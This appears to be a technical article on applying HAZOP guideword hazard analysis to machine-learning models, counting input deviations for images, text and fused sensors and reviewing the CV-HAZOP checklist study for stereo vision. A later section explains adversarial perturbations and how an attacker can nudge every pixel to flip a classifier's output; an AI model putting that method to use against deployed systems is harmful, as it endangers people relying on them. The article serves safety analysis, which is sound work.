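# The explosion of possible input deviations when guideword hazard analysis is applied to image, text and sensor-fusion models

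## How guidewords and parameters produce a finite list of deviations

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team searches a design for ways the finished system could depart from what its designers intended. The team takes the system one part at a time and pairs short prompts, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", with properties such as flow and pressure. Each pairing suggests something that could go wrong ("no flow"), and the team asks what would cause it and what would follow. Engineers at the British company ICI developed the method in the mid-1960s to assess new chemical plants (Pumfrey, 1999, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*). It has since spread to railways, medical devices, software and draft contracts. Safety engineers now also apply it to machine-learning models that take in images, text or the merged signals of several sensors, and these inputs can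 deviate in more ways than any team could write down. This difficulty is new because the list of deviations for a chemical plant is short.

The international standard for the method, IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2016), describes HAZOP as "a structured and systematic technique for examining a defined system". It uses "part" and "property" for what plant engineers usually call nodes and parameters.

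### The procedure

According to the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), five to eight people usually take part in a HAZOP study, including designers and operating staff, with an experienced chairperson. They work from a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments.

The team first divides the system into nodes, which are parts it examines as units. In a plant, a node is usually a length of pipe or a vessel. IEC advises small nodes where the system is complex or the risk is high, and larger ones elsewhere to save time. Under the Australian guideline, the team picks a pipe that carries a major flow into the section, marks it on the drawing with a dotted line in pale felt pen, and highlights it fully after discussing it, so that anyone can see what the team has covered.

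For each node, the designer explains the design intent, which is the behaviour they want or specify. For example, a pipe might have to carry a certain liquid to a tank at a certain rate, pressure and temperature. The rest of the study depends on this statement, because "more flow" has no meaning without an intended flow to compare it with.

The team derives its parameters, the properties to which it will apply the guidewords, from the intent. IEC concedes that selecting them is "to some extent a subjective decision". Primatech, an American process-safety consultancy, warns against the common shortcut of picking parameters from a ready-made checklist, because teams that do so probably miss scenarios. It recommends working out the intent of each node afresh.

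The guidewords are the prompts. Applying one guideword to one parameter gives a deviation, a departure from the design intent. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and considers whether existing safeguards are enough. If they are not, the team records an action and names a person to carry it out. The New South Wales Department of Planning tells teams to find problems in the meeting and leave most of the solving for later. Early study teams often recorded only the hazardous deviations. Pumfrey reports that by 1999 most teams recorded every deviation they discussed, with a reason wherever they judged one acceptable, so that later readers could check what had been dismissed.

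### A pipe with three parameters

IEC lists seven basic guidewords. The table gives their meanings and applies them to a pipe carrying liquid hydrocarbon, with flow, pressure and temperature as the parameters. A dash marks a pairing that has no useful meaning.

| Guideword | Meaning | Flow | Pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | No flow | Vacuum | — |
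| More | Quantitative increase | Too much flow | High pressure | High temperature |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Too little flow | Low pressure | Low temperature |
| As well as | Qualitative increase | Impurities such as water or air | — | — |
| Part of | Qualitative decrease | A component of the mixture missing | — | — |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Backflow | — | — |
| Other than | Complete substitution | A different material | — | — |

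Three parameters and seven guidewords make 21 pairings, and dropping nine leaves the team with 12 deviations to discuss. IEC expects some pairings to be dropped, and Primatech gives "no temperature" as an example of one without meaning. Which pairings to drop is partly a matter of judgement. *HAZOP* (Borrelli, 2015), a chapter of a textbook on risk assessment, keeps 14 of the same 21 because it adds a pressure difference and an explosion under pressure. An explosion looks more like the consequence of a deviation than a deviation, and Primatech lists confusing the two as a common mistake.

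Pumfrey reproduces part of a worked study by the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, on a line that pumps hydrocarbon from storage through a settling tank to a reactor. "No flow" could come from an empty store or a failed pump. The reactor would then lose its feed and polymer would form in a heat exchanger, so the team asks for a low-level alarm on the settling tank. "More flow" could happen if someone bypassed the level control valve by mistake. The tank would then overfill, so the team's actions include a high-level alarm and a procedure for locking off the bypass. Under "more temperature", an overheated store raises the pressure in the line. When parameters depend on one another, as temperature and pressure do here, the team enters one deviation and lists the other among its consequences.

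For a whole plant with *n* nodes, *p* parameters at each node and *g* guidewords, the team faces at most *n* × *p* × *g* pairings, a number that grows only in proportion to the size of the plant. This is only a rough count of the deviations, because one pairing can hold several. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* points out that "more reaction" can mean a faster reaction or a larger quantity of product, and Primatech finds both a chemical reaction and foaming under "as well as flow".

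Even a short list of deviations takes hours to review. Primatech estimates two hours for a simple node, two to four for a moderate one and four to six or more for a complex one. A plant with fifty moderate nodes would therefore take the team 100 to 200 hours, and a team could not review a list a thousand times longer in this way.

### Why the list stays short

The drawing fixes where one pipe ends and the next begins, so the team has a finite set of nodes before the discussion starts. Engineers can divide the same plant into nodes in different ways. Primatech expects equivalent results from different divisions, but adds that no one has proved this empirically. IEC requires an accurate and complete representation of the design before the study. The list of guidewords is also fixed in advance. A team may add to the basic seven, for instance "early", "late", "before" and "after" for time and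 sequence, but it must choose the additions before the examination begins.

A short list of deviations is of little use if it omits most of the possible problems. The New South Wales Department of Planning claims that guidewords lead the team through "every conceivable way in which operation could deviate from the design intention". IEC says the result is comprehensive only if the parameters cover all aspects of the intent and the guidewords cover all possible deviations.

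A fluid in a pipe comes close to meeting that condition because many of its physical properties depend on one another. Gibbs's phase rule gives the number of intensive quantities (those that do not depend on the amount of material) that can vary independently in a mixture at equilibrium. The number is *F* = *C* − *Φ* + 2, where *C* is the number of chemical components and *Φ* the number of phases, such as liquid and vapour. For one pure liquid, *F* is 2. Pressure and temperature then determine density and viscosity, so a team that has asked about pressure and temperature need not ask separately about the other two. Composition, flow rate and flow direction account for most of the other ways the stream can vary.

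Liquids foam, polymerise and carry solids, and plants start up, shut down and undergo maintenance, so Borrelli's full table has 13 parameters, including level, agitation and vibration. With seven guidewords, that makes 91 pairings. Just over half of them have an entry, and the whole table fits on a page.

### One deviation at a time

The table of guidewords and parameters lists each deviation separately. It doesn't include joint deviations, in which two or more deviations are present at the same time, such as high pressure together with backflow. This saves a great deal of work, because the 12 deviations of the example pipe would form 66 pairs and 220 triples. Some deviations exclude each other (no flow and more flow, for instance), but most do not.

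HAZOP can still take such combinations into account. Pumfrey writes that the analysis "starts with single deviations", but he expects the team to consider other causal factors when it investigates the effects of each one. The method has no prompts for these factors, so the team considers only those its members think of.

Plant engineers have a stricter rule about causes, which they call "double jeopardy". *HAZOP Challenges Explained* (Hume, 2024) defines double jeopardy as two unrelated initiating events that happen at the same time, such as a heat-exchanger tube rupturing during a failure of the instrument air supply. Many teams leave such cases out. A deviation followed by the failure of a safeguard does not count as double jeopardy, because a HAZOP has to consider whether the safeguards would work.

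The Process Improvement Institute, another consultancy, illustrates the reasoning with a reactor that gets too much catalyst while its agitator fails. If the plant has enough safeguards against each fault by itself, it very likely has enough against the rare combination, and the rule spares the team long discussions of pairs. The argument depends largely on such combinations being rare. Two independent faults that are each present for one hour in a hundred will coincide for one hour in ten thousand. For independent causes that occur at almost the same time, the Process Improvement Institute estimates the chance at about one in 10,000 per year.

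The rule's weak point is its assumption that failures are independent. Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA* (process hazard analysis) describes two distillation columns, each with its own level controller. More reliable controllers protect against either one failing, but not against a control engineer entering the wrong set point in both. The double failure can also have worse consequences than either single failure, because the two columns together can send more liquid into the shared overhead system than it can handle. A team that judged each failure minor may have seen no need for a safeguard. The Process Improvement Institute gives an example involving human error. If fatigue during a plant's start-up makes every error 20 times as likely, two errors together become 400 times as likely. The institute does not apply the rule in its own studies.

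*Przeoczone zagrożenie* (2025), in the Polish technical-inspection magazine *Inspektor*, goes further, attributing most disasters in process plants to multiple failures, including hidden faults and shared mechanisms, and criticising teams for dismissing causes as double jeopardy too hastily. These critics mostly accept that a team may set aside two truly unrelated events, but they think teams call events unrelated too easily. The convention is reliable only if teams judge correctly which events are unrelated.

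### From pipes to data flows

Software has no pipes, and the UK Ministry of Defence notes in its guidance that HAZOP suits process hazards best and needs modification for others. Pumfrey's thesis contains one of the early modifications, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design, or SHARD. Its equivalent of the pipe is the information flow between two components of a computer system. Pumfrey treats each communication as a service, the delivery of a piece of information with a specific value at a particular time, and asks how the delivery could fail. That gives five guidewords:

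- Omission: the information never arrives.
- Commission: information arrives when the system did not require it.
- Early: it arrives too soon, by the clock or relative to other events.
- Late: it arrives after it should.
- Value: it arrives with the wrong content.

The analyst starts at the system's outputs and works backwards. If no failure of a given output is hazardous, the flows that feed only that output need little more than a note saying so. This keeps the study small, but it can still be slow. In one trial on an aircraft subsystem, a team of five spent two days on seven flows, partly because some members could not read the design notation. The team confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described.

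Four of the five guidewords concern whether and when a message arrives. The fifth, "value", covers every error in the message's content. Pumfrey offers no further generic prompts for value errors because they depend too much on the application. He does tell analysts to study the items in a record separately when the receiving component uses them differently, as with a lift controller's speed and direction. For communications systems, he recommends treating the message content as a single item. In his example of a digital telephone exchange, no one can work out the effect of every possible corruption of the digitised speech, so the analyst assumes that the damaged call is to the emergency services and concentrates on lost or misrouted packets.

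The simplification is sound for a telephone exchange, which passes speech along without acting on what the callers say. But a speech recogniser or a camera-based pedestrian detector exists to interpret the content of its input. SHARD would still apply five guidewords to that input, but nearly all the interesting failures would fall under one of them.

The count can also grow when analysts take more parameters from a software design. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes them from diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design. One task of a robotic walking aid, helping a patient to stand up, has nine conditions that must hold before, during or after it. Applying six guidewords to each condition gives 54 possible deviations for this task, which is one of 15. Guiochet warns that HAZOP "suffers from combinatorial explosion" when analysts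 consider too many deviations or go into too much detail.

### Terms for inputs without a drawing

For a model that interprets images or text, the counterpart of the fluid's state is the input space, the set of all inputs the model could receive, such as all images of a given size. Its raw coordinates are pixels or characters, which are far too numerous to serve as parameters. Analysts therefore look for semantic parameters, properties of an input that people can name, such as the weather, the time of day or a pedestrian's pose. All inputs that have the same value for every semantic parameter form a cell. If weather, time of day and pose are the only parameters, one cell contains every picture of a standing pedestrian in rain at dusk.

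An ontology can supply the names. It is an explicit, structured list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. For road traffic, it might state that a cyclist is a road user and that a lane belongs to a road. The operational design domain (ODD) sets the outer limit. It is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight.

The term "triggering condition" comes from ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard that covers hazards arising from inadequate specifications or limited performance. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) explain it as a combination of conditions in a driving scenario that activates such a weakness and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. When a detector misses an object, the triggering condition includes the object itself and whatever made it harder to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual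 appearance. A triggering condition may therefore combine several deviations from the start, whereas a HAZOP of a pipe begins with one.

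## Counting the deviations of an image, a text and a set of sensors

A guideword table grows slowly, because each new parameter adds only as many pairings as there are guidewords. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision with 17 guidewords and 52 parameters, ranging from the light sources in a scene to the camera's electronics. If each pairing counts as one deviation, the table has 52 × 17 = 884 deviations. That is nearly ten times the size of Borrelli's table for a chemical plant, but experts can still work through it.

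The number of possible deviations becomes unmanageable because a raw image or text has no short list of parameters, several deviations can be present at once, and the effect of a deviation can change with its context.

### Inputs with no short list of parameters

Zendel and colleagues use an image of 640 by 480 pixels as their example. If each pixel has one of 256 brightness values (8 bits), the input space contains 256^307,200 images, or about 10^739,811.

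A text has fewer positions than an image but more choices at each. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible texts of 100 tokens, or about 10^470.

A system that fuses several sensors takes in a reading from each, so the sizes of their input spaces multiply and the exponents add. The table illustrates this with a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The assumed sweep contains 100,000 distances, each stored in 16 bits.

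| Input | Choices | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 100 tokens | 50,000 at each of 100 positions | about 10^470 |
| Lidar sweep | 65,536 at each of 100,000 points | about 10^481,648 |
| Greyscale image, 640 × 480 | 256 at each of 307,200 pixels | about 10^739,811 |
| The image and the sweep together | product of the two | about 10^1,221,459 |

A large input space does not by itself make a HAZOP impractical. Three 16-bit gauges on a pipe, for flow, pressure and temperature, can show about 280 trillion combinations of readings, yet a team covers them with 12 deviations because it treats, for example, every pressure above some limit as "high pressure".

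If a team treated each of an image's 307,200 pixels as a parameter, seven guidewords would give 2,150,400 deviations. That count grows only linearly with the number of pixels, but almost none of the deviations would mean anything. A designer can say what pressure a pipe should carry but not how bright pixel 150,000 should be, so "more brightness at pixel 150,000" is not a departure from any intent.

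Tokens have the same problem. Replacing one token in the 100-token text gives about 5 million variants, and replacing two gives about 12 trillion. Many of these variants are gibberish, but changing "now" to "not" can reverse an instruction. The guidewords "more" and "less" do not help a team find that change, because a vocabulary has no scale on which "not" lies above or below "now".

### Deviations that occur together

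Analysts can apply guidewords to parameters that people can name instead of to pixels, as Zendel and colleagues did. But several of these parameters can deviate in the same image. With *p* parameters and *g* guidewords, exactly *t* parameters can deviate, each under one guideword, in C(*p*, *t*) × *g*^*t* ways, where C(*p*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* parameters out of *p*. The table applies this formula to 52 parameters and 17 guidewords, with five minutes of discussion for each case and 2,000 working hours a year.

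| Parameters that deviate | Calculation | Cases | Time to discuss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 52 × 17 | 884 | 74 hours |
| Two | 1,326 × 17 × 17 | 383,214 | 16 years |
| Three | 22,100 × 17 × 17 × 17 | 108,577,300 | 4,500 years |

The count of pairs excludes cases where two guidewords apply to the same parameter, which would add another 7,072. If any number of parameters may deviate at once, there are 18^52 possibilities, about 2 × 10^65, because each parameter can have any one of 17 deviations or none.

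The plant engineers' rule about double jeopardy depends on such pairs being rare, but they become more common as the number of parameters grows. If each of 52 parameters deviates independently in 1% of images, about 10% of images have at least two deviations, because the parameters form 1,326 possible pairs. If each deviates in 5% of images, nearly 75% of images have at least two.

Visual deviations are often not independent either. Rain can dim the light, put drops on the lens and make the road reflect headlights at the same time. The Process Improvement Institute concedes that HAZOP "is not great at finding" such combinations. Its teams still discuss any that members bring up, on the grounds that someone has probably seen them happen.

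Sensor fusion makes joint deviations more numerous and more important. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar have ten parameters each, and a team applies seven guidewords to every parameter. Each sensor then has 70 possible deviations, which gives 210 single deviations across the three sensors and 70 × 70 × 70 = 343,000 combinations with one deviation in each sensor.

Engineers fuse sensors partly so that if one fails, the others can compensate. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) turn this into a formal requirement that a simulated car must not collide with anything shortly after a fault in one sensor. A car that meets this requirement could still crash when two sensors fail together, and a table of single deviations has no entry for that case.

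### The same deviation in different contexts

A context is a set of conditions that the system should be able to handle, so it is not a deviation. Night, for example, is part of the operational design domain of a car built to drive at night. But a failed headlight has different consequences at night and at noon, or on an empty motorway and near a school. A thorough team would therefore have to discuss each deviation in every context. Plants also have contexts, such as start-up and shutdown, but only a few.

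The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each condition can take, as *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) explains in its account of gaps in training data. Ten conditions with four values each give 4^10 = 1,048,576 contexts. If the team discussed 884 single deviations in each context, it would have about 927 million cases to cover, not counting pairs of deviations.

Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, think that describing driving conditions can easily require 50 categories. Even if each category had only two values, such as day and night, covering every combination would take 2^50 tests, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Running them at one simulated test per second would take about 36 million years. Cheng and Yan call this unrealistic for most applications and instead cover every combination of values for any two or three categories,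 as a covering array does.

### Why the counts do not settle the matter

Nobody knows how many of these possible inputs are realistic, but they must be a tiny fraction. Nearly all of the 10^739,811 images look like the static on an untuned television. A billion cameras recording 30 images a second for a century would produce only about 10^20 images. Most of the 10^470 texts are strings of unrelated words. These numbers therefore do not prove that HAZOP is useless for such models.

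For contexts, too, the full product is only an upper limit, because some combinations are impossible (snow in a heatwave) and others make no difference. *Blind-Spot Mass* therefore distinguishes the full number of states from a smaller "effective" number. For example, software can correct for the orientation of a wearable motion sensor, so analysts need not treat each orientation as a separate condition.

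Many deviations also lead to the same hazard. Guiochet counted them in three robot projects.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations with an interpretation | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot arm for factories | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| Walking aid | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| Robot that carries parts between workstations | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's work, and Guiochet concludes that no combinatorial explosion occurred. Most of the pairings had no useful interpretation. The rest overlapped a good deal, with about 37 interpreted deviations per hazard for the robot arm but only about five for the robot that carries parts.

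The analysts found this overlap by going through the deviations, so they could not have used it to decide in advance which ones to skip. They were also working with conditions such as "the robot is in front of the patient", which an analyst can take from a diagram, but there is no such diagram for the contents of a camera image.

### The assumption behind every reduction

Every way of reducing the count uses one discussion or one test to cover many inputs. According to Zendel and colleagues, the usual approach is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes and test the system on one representative of each. They add that these classes are hard to define in computer vision, because nobody knows how to describe mathematically all the images that show a tree.

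Semantic parameters provide a working definition. Let *s*(*x*) be the list of semantic values of an input *x*, so that inputs with the same list belong to the same cell. Let *e*(*x*) be the verdict on the model's output for *x*, either acceptable or unacceptable. It is safe to let one input stand for its whole cell only if the following holds for all inputs *x* and *y*:

if *s*(*x*) = *s*(*y*), then *e*(*x*) = *e*(*y*).

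The model must succeed on every input in a cell or fail on every one. Otherwise, a successful test of one input may reveal little about the rest. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class of inputs homogeneous if it meets this condition. If engineers knew that every cell was homogeneous, one successful test in each would prove the whole program correct, so showing that the cells are homogeneous is about as hard as proving correctness. Hamlet and Taylor were writing about ordinary software, but the problem applies equally to models that interpret images.

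Their example is a program that takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle. A tester can try one equilateral triangle and get the right answer, but the program may still get another equilateral triangle wrong. The tester would have to examine the program itself to rule that out.

Cheng and Yan respond by weakening the condition. Under what they call believed equivalence, experts propose the categories, and only inputs from the current test set must get the same verdict when they fall in the same cell. Suppose the categories are day or night, and vehicle ahead or no vehicle ahead. All tested daytime images with a vehicle ahead must then get the same verdict. If the detector misses a white trailer in heavy snow, the engineers either correct the model or refine the categories, for example by separating out snowy images.

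This version is easier to satisfy than it looks. A test set with one image per cell cannot violate it, because no cell has a second image to compare. Engineers can also restore consistency by adding a category that separates the conflicting image from the others in its cell. Cheng and Yan prove that this always works, but each new two-valued category doubles the number of possible cells.

Hamlet and Taylor consider partitions essential for finding failures, especially rare and catastrophic ones, which a tester can target by building a class around them. But they criticise the use of successful tests as evidence that a program is reliable. A HAZOP team mainly looks for failures, so this criticism applies much less to the hazards the team finds than to the cells it dismisses as harmless.

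Some cells are mixed because the list of parameters is too short. Tuncali and colleagues ran an object detector on four simulated scenes that differed only in the type of car, its colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. When the car and trousers were blue, the detector found both the car and the pedestrian. When the car and trousers were white, it missed the car. When they were white and the car was a different type, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. A cell defined as "car and pedestrian ahead" would contain all four scenes. Adding the type of car and the two colours as parameters would separate them, but would also create many more cells.

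### Small changes to the pixels

Adding parameters does not help when someone alters an image by amounts too small to see, because the altered image has the same nameable properties as the original. Such an alteration can still change a classifier's output, and researchers then call it an adversarial perturbation. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) credit this finding to two papers from 2014 and 2015, by Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and others.

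A common rule for these alterations is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, such as 4 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the reason, which is that the correct label should stay the same if the pixel values do not change too much. The original and the altered image then lie in the same cell and have the same correct label, but the model gets one right and the other wrong, which violates the condition.

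With a limit of four steps in either direction, each pixel can take up to nine values, so a single 640 by 480 photograph has as many as 9^307,200 variants, or about 10^293,143. Few of them may fool the model, but an attacker does not have to find one by chance. If a model scored an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, the attacker could move every pixel four steps in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change would have a tiny effect, but the effects of all 307,200 would add up. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for such small changes they often behave much like one.

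Over a decade of research on defences has reduced the problem but not removed it. The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, adds altered images to the training data. Reznik and colleagues examined four classifiers trained this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The most resistant one labelled 79.7% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. An attack that could change each pixel value by up to four steps made it mislabel 174 of the images it had labelled correctly, which lowered its accuracy to 62.3%.

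*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a larger drop across 30 defended ImageNet models, from an average of 73.1% on unaltered images to 46.7% under attack. On unaltered images, these models also scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average than undefended models with the same architecture. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered picture of a pizza that three commercial systems described as elephants.

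Even a classifier that resisted every small change could group images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two defended classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with individual participants about half the time, while the majority of the other participants agreed with each individual at least 85% of the time.

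The design explains part of this result. Two classifiers that give opposite answers to a two-way question cannot both agree with the same person, so their average must be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other defended classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap may well be smaller for ordinary photographs, since the researchers chose these pictures to provoke disagreement.

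Adversarial perturbations refute the claim that models behave alike within every cell, but a safety engineer could object that most hazards in a HAZOP do not involve anyone tampering with pixels. Tuncali and colleagues also point out that a car's control system tolerates some errors, so an attack that fools the detector may not affect the car's behaviour in the same way. These attacks do not show how often ordinary inputs in the same cell produce different behaviour. Engineers would have to estimate that by sampling within cells, as proposals for statistical equivalence classes do.

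### What counting can and cannot show

By counting deviations before it starts, a team can rule out a complete analysis if it would be too much work, or estimate the work in a partial one and decide how much to do. For example, adding an eighteenth guideword to Zendel and colleagues' table would create 52 new single deviations but 46,410 new pairs.

The team cannot tell from these counts how many hazards it will miss. The 884 single deviations make up only 0.0008% of all the singles, pairs and triples, but hazards need not be spread evenly among them. Examining the single deviations would point the team to every dangerous combination if each one contained a deviation that was dangerous by itself, but to none if the danger arose only from combinations. How many hazards the single deviations reveal depends on the model and its surroundings, and the team would need experiments to find out.

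## A year-long expert study: HAZOP applied to computer vision

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in the magazine *ERCIM News* that nine experts took a year to work through the table of 52 parameters and 17 guidewords. The work took this long partly because several people interpreted each combination separately, then met to compare and merge their answers. Zendel and colleagues report that at least three of the four authors covered each part of the system. The resulting checklist, CV-HAZOP, is probably the most thorough published attempt to apply guidewords to images.

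They preferred HAZOP to two other common methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis, because analysts can use it when they start out knowing little about a system and because the guidewords give them ideas.

### From pixels to the path of light

Zendel and colleagues analyzed how an image comes about rather than how its pixels could change. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, and strikes an object, which may reflect it onto other objects. Some of the light reaches an observer (their word for the camera), which turns it into digital data. An algorithm then extracts information from the data. Information about the scene can be lost or distorted at every step, and the experts assigned each problem to the step where it first arises.

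The team turned this model's five components into seven locations, its term for nodes. It added an "objects" location for effects that involve more than one object, and split the camera into two locations, one for the optics and mechanics and one for the electronics.

| Location | Some of its parameters | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Number, position, spectrum, intensity | A lamp flickers 50 times a second |
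| Medium | Transparency, particles | Particles move so fast that they blur |
| Object | Texture, reflectance, complexity | A surface is partly shiny and partly dull |
| Objects | Number, positions, transparency | One object hides another |
| Observer: optics and mechanics | Aperture, transmittance | Reflections between lenses leave a ghost image |
| Observer: electronics | Exposure, resolution | The exposure is too short |
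| Algorithm | Models | The algorithm relies on an incomplete model |

In an expanded version of the study, reprinted in Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), the authors warn that using too few parameters leaves gaps and using too many wastes effort. But nothing in the model determines the right number, because a street scene has no counterpart to the phase rule for fluids.

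The 17 guidewords are the seven basic ones from plant studies plus ten the team added, five for space and five for time. The spatial ones include "where else", for light that arrives from an unexpected direction, and "spatial periodic", for anything that repeats in a regular pattern. The temporal ones include "faster/slower" and "before/after". Five such pairs of opposites are each counted as one guideword. Counting the opposites separately would give 22 guidewords and 1,144 combinations instead of 884.

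The experts ended up with 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several meanings. Some combinations have none, such as "close" or "remote" applied to a camera's electronics. An entry counted as meaningful if any one contributor could interpret it.

The published list is longer still, at 1,470 rows. Of the first 131 rows in a copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, all about light sources, five contain the word "MISSING" and many others only refer the reader to another row. Such rows probably account for much of the difference.

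A "hazard" on this list is also milder than one in a chemical plant. Zendel explains that it mostly means poorer sensor data and therefore poorer output, whereas a classical hazard can injure or kill someone. Because the list is generic, and the same stereo camera might guide a car or measure parcels, engineers still have to work out which errors could cause an accident in their own application.

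### Three entries from guideword to hazard

For each entry, the experts wrote down what the combination of guideword and parameter could mean, how it would affect the image, and how that could mislead an algorithm. The three examples below come from stereo vision, in which two side-by-side cameras view the same scene. A stereo algorithm finds the same point in both images and uses the shift in its position between them to calculate how far away it is.

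Entry 445 applies the guideword "no" to an object's texture, meaning that the object has none, as with a smooth white wall. Every patch of the wall resembles its neighbours, so the algorithm cannot reliably match a patch in one image with the same patch in the other.

Entry 584 applies "spatial periodic" to the positions of objects, so the same kind of object appears at regular intervals, like the bars of a railing. The algorithm has plenty of texture, but it may match one bar with the next and calculate the wrong distance.

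Entry 1123 applies the guideword "less" to the exposure of the camera's electronics. The exposure time is shorter than expected, so the sensor captures less light. Dark parts of the image lose their detail, and the algorithm again finds nothing to match.

Only the short exposure resembles a fault in a process plant, because the camera's designer intended a different value. Nobody designed the wall or the railing for a camera, so the experts had no design intent to compare them with. They used their own expectations instead, and the phrase "than expected" recurs in the list. Two analysts with different expectations could therefore disagree about whether a scene deviates.

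### Fitting the list to stereo vision

Before applying the generic list, engineers have to define a task and the conditions under which a system should perform it. Zendel and colleagues chose a stereo algorithm that calculates a distance for every pixel, indoors or on the road, including in snow, fog and rain. To keep the work manageable, they considered only greyscale images, assumed the two cameras were perfectly synchronised, and ignored information from earlier images.

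Six experts, some of them new to the method, then went through the 947 entries. They rejected 552 as not applicable. They could not decide on another 106, because the existing test images did not contain enough information to tell whether the hazard was present. The remaining 289, or 31% of the total, were relevant, and the experts made about a fifth of these more specific before using them.

They then looked for the 289 hazards in three public datasets commonly used to test stereo algorithms. The two Middlebury datasets show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows roads filmed from a car.

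| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

Even if no hazard appeared in more than one dataset, the three together would contain only 167 of the 289 relevant hazards. At least 122, or 42%, were missing from all three. Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, a lack of texture, or one object hiding another. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and interacting light sources were absent.

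This use of the checklist is practical because each missing entry describes a picture someone could take. The counts are only approximate, however. The experts divided the hazards among themselves and did not report how often two of them would have agreed. They were also only required to mark each hazard once per dataset, so the reported number of image pairs with a hazard is a minimum.

### Testing whether the marked areas are difficult

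Zendel and colleagues then tested whether algorithms make more mistakes where the experts had marked a hazard. They ran six conventional stereo matching algorithms, published between 1998 and 2014, and compared the results with the correct distances. A pixel counted as wrong if its calculated shift between the two images was off by at least two pixels, or if the algorithm returned no value for it.

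They calculated the share of wrong pixels in four kinds of area:

- the exact outline that an expert had drawn around a hazard
- a rectangle of the same size in the same place
- a rectangle of the same size in a random place in the same image
- the whole image, except for a strip at the left edge, in every image of the dataset

The table shows the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate for whole images. A ratio of 1 would mean the marked areas were no harder than the rest.

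| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block matching | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census matching | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Semi-global matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Cross-scale aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, with an average of 1.61. Both extremes, 1.05 and 2.23, come from KITTI.

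The rectangles around the hazards had clearly higher error rates than the random ones, and the exact outlines mostly had higher rates still, so the difficulty lay in the places the experts had marked. The random rectangles had about the same error rates as whole images. This rules out two other explanations, that small areas produce higher error rates in general or that the experts had picked difficult images.

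The expanded version adds a statistical test with 100 random rectangles for each marked area. Across all algorithms, the marked areas were significantly harder than the random ones. For cross-scale aggregation alone, the marked areas were also harder, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

KITTI is the weakest part of the evidence. Its reference distances come from a laser scanner, which is also unreliable on reflections, transparent objects and very dark surfaces. The scanner supplied a distance for 46% of all pixels but only about 37% of those in the marked areas. The researchers had to leave out the pixels without a distance, which probably included many of the hardest ones.

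The controls also don't separate the effect of the checklist from the skill of the people using it. A computer vision expert could have pointed out blank walls and glare without any guidewords. The study did not ask a second group of experts to mark difficult areas without seeing the list, which would have shown how much the list adds. The ratios combine all the hazards in a dataset, so they don't show that each hazard does harm. At most 167 of the 947 entries, or 18%, were used in the experiment.

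### How complete the list is

Zendel and colleagues say they aim for an exhaustive checklist, and they propose to make test datasets complete by including every relevant hazard on it. They write in *ERCIM News* that they hope to replace a million kilometres of test driving with the right 100. They do not consider the list final and want to add lessons from tests and from systems in use.

The experiment with the marked areas cannot settle whether the list is complete, because it started from listed hazards and looked for errors. A test of completeness would start from the errors and ask how many of them involve a listed hazard. Bayes' rule connects the two:

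share of errors inside marked areas = error ratio × share of pixels inside marked areas

If the marked areas made up 10% of the pixels, then at the average ratio of 1.61 they would contain 16% of the errors, and the other 84% would lie elsewhere. Some of those would come from listed hazards that nobody had marked, since the experts needed only one example of each. Others might come from hazards missing from the list. The published ratios don't show how many errors came from each source.

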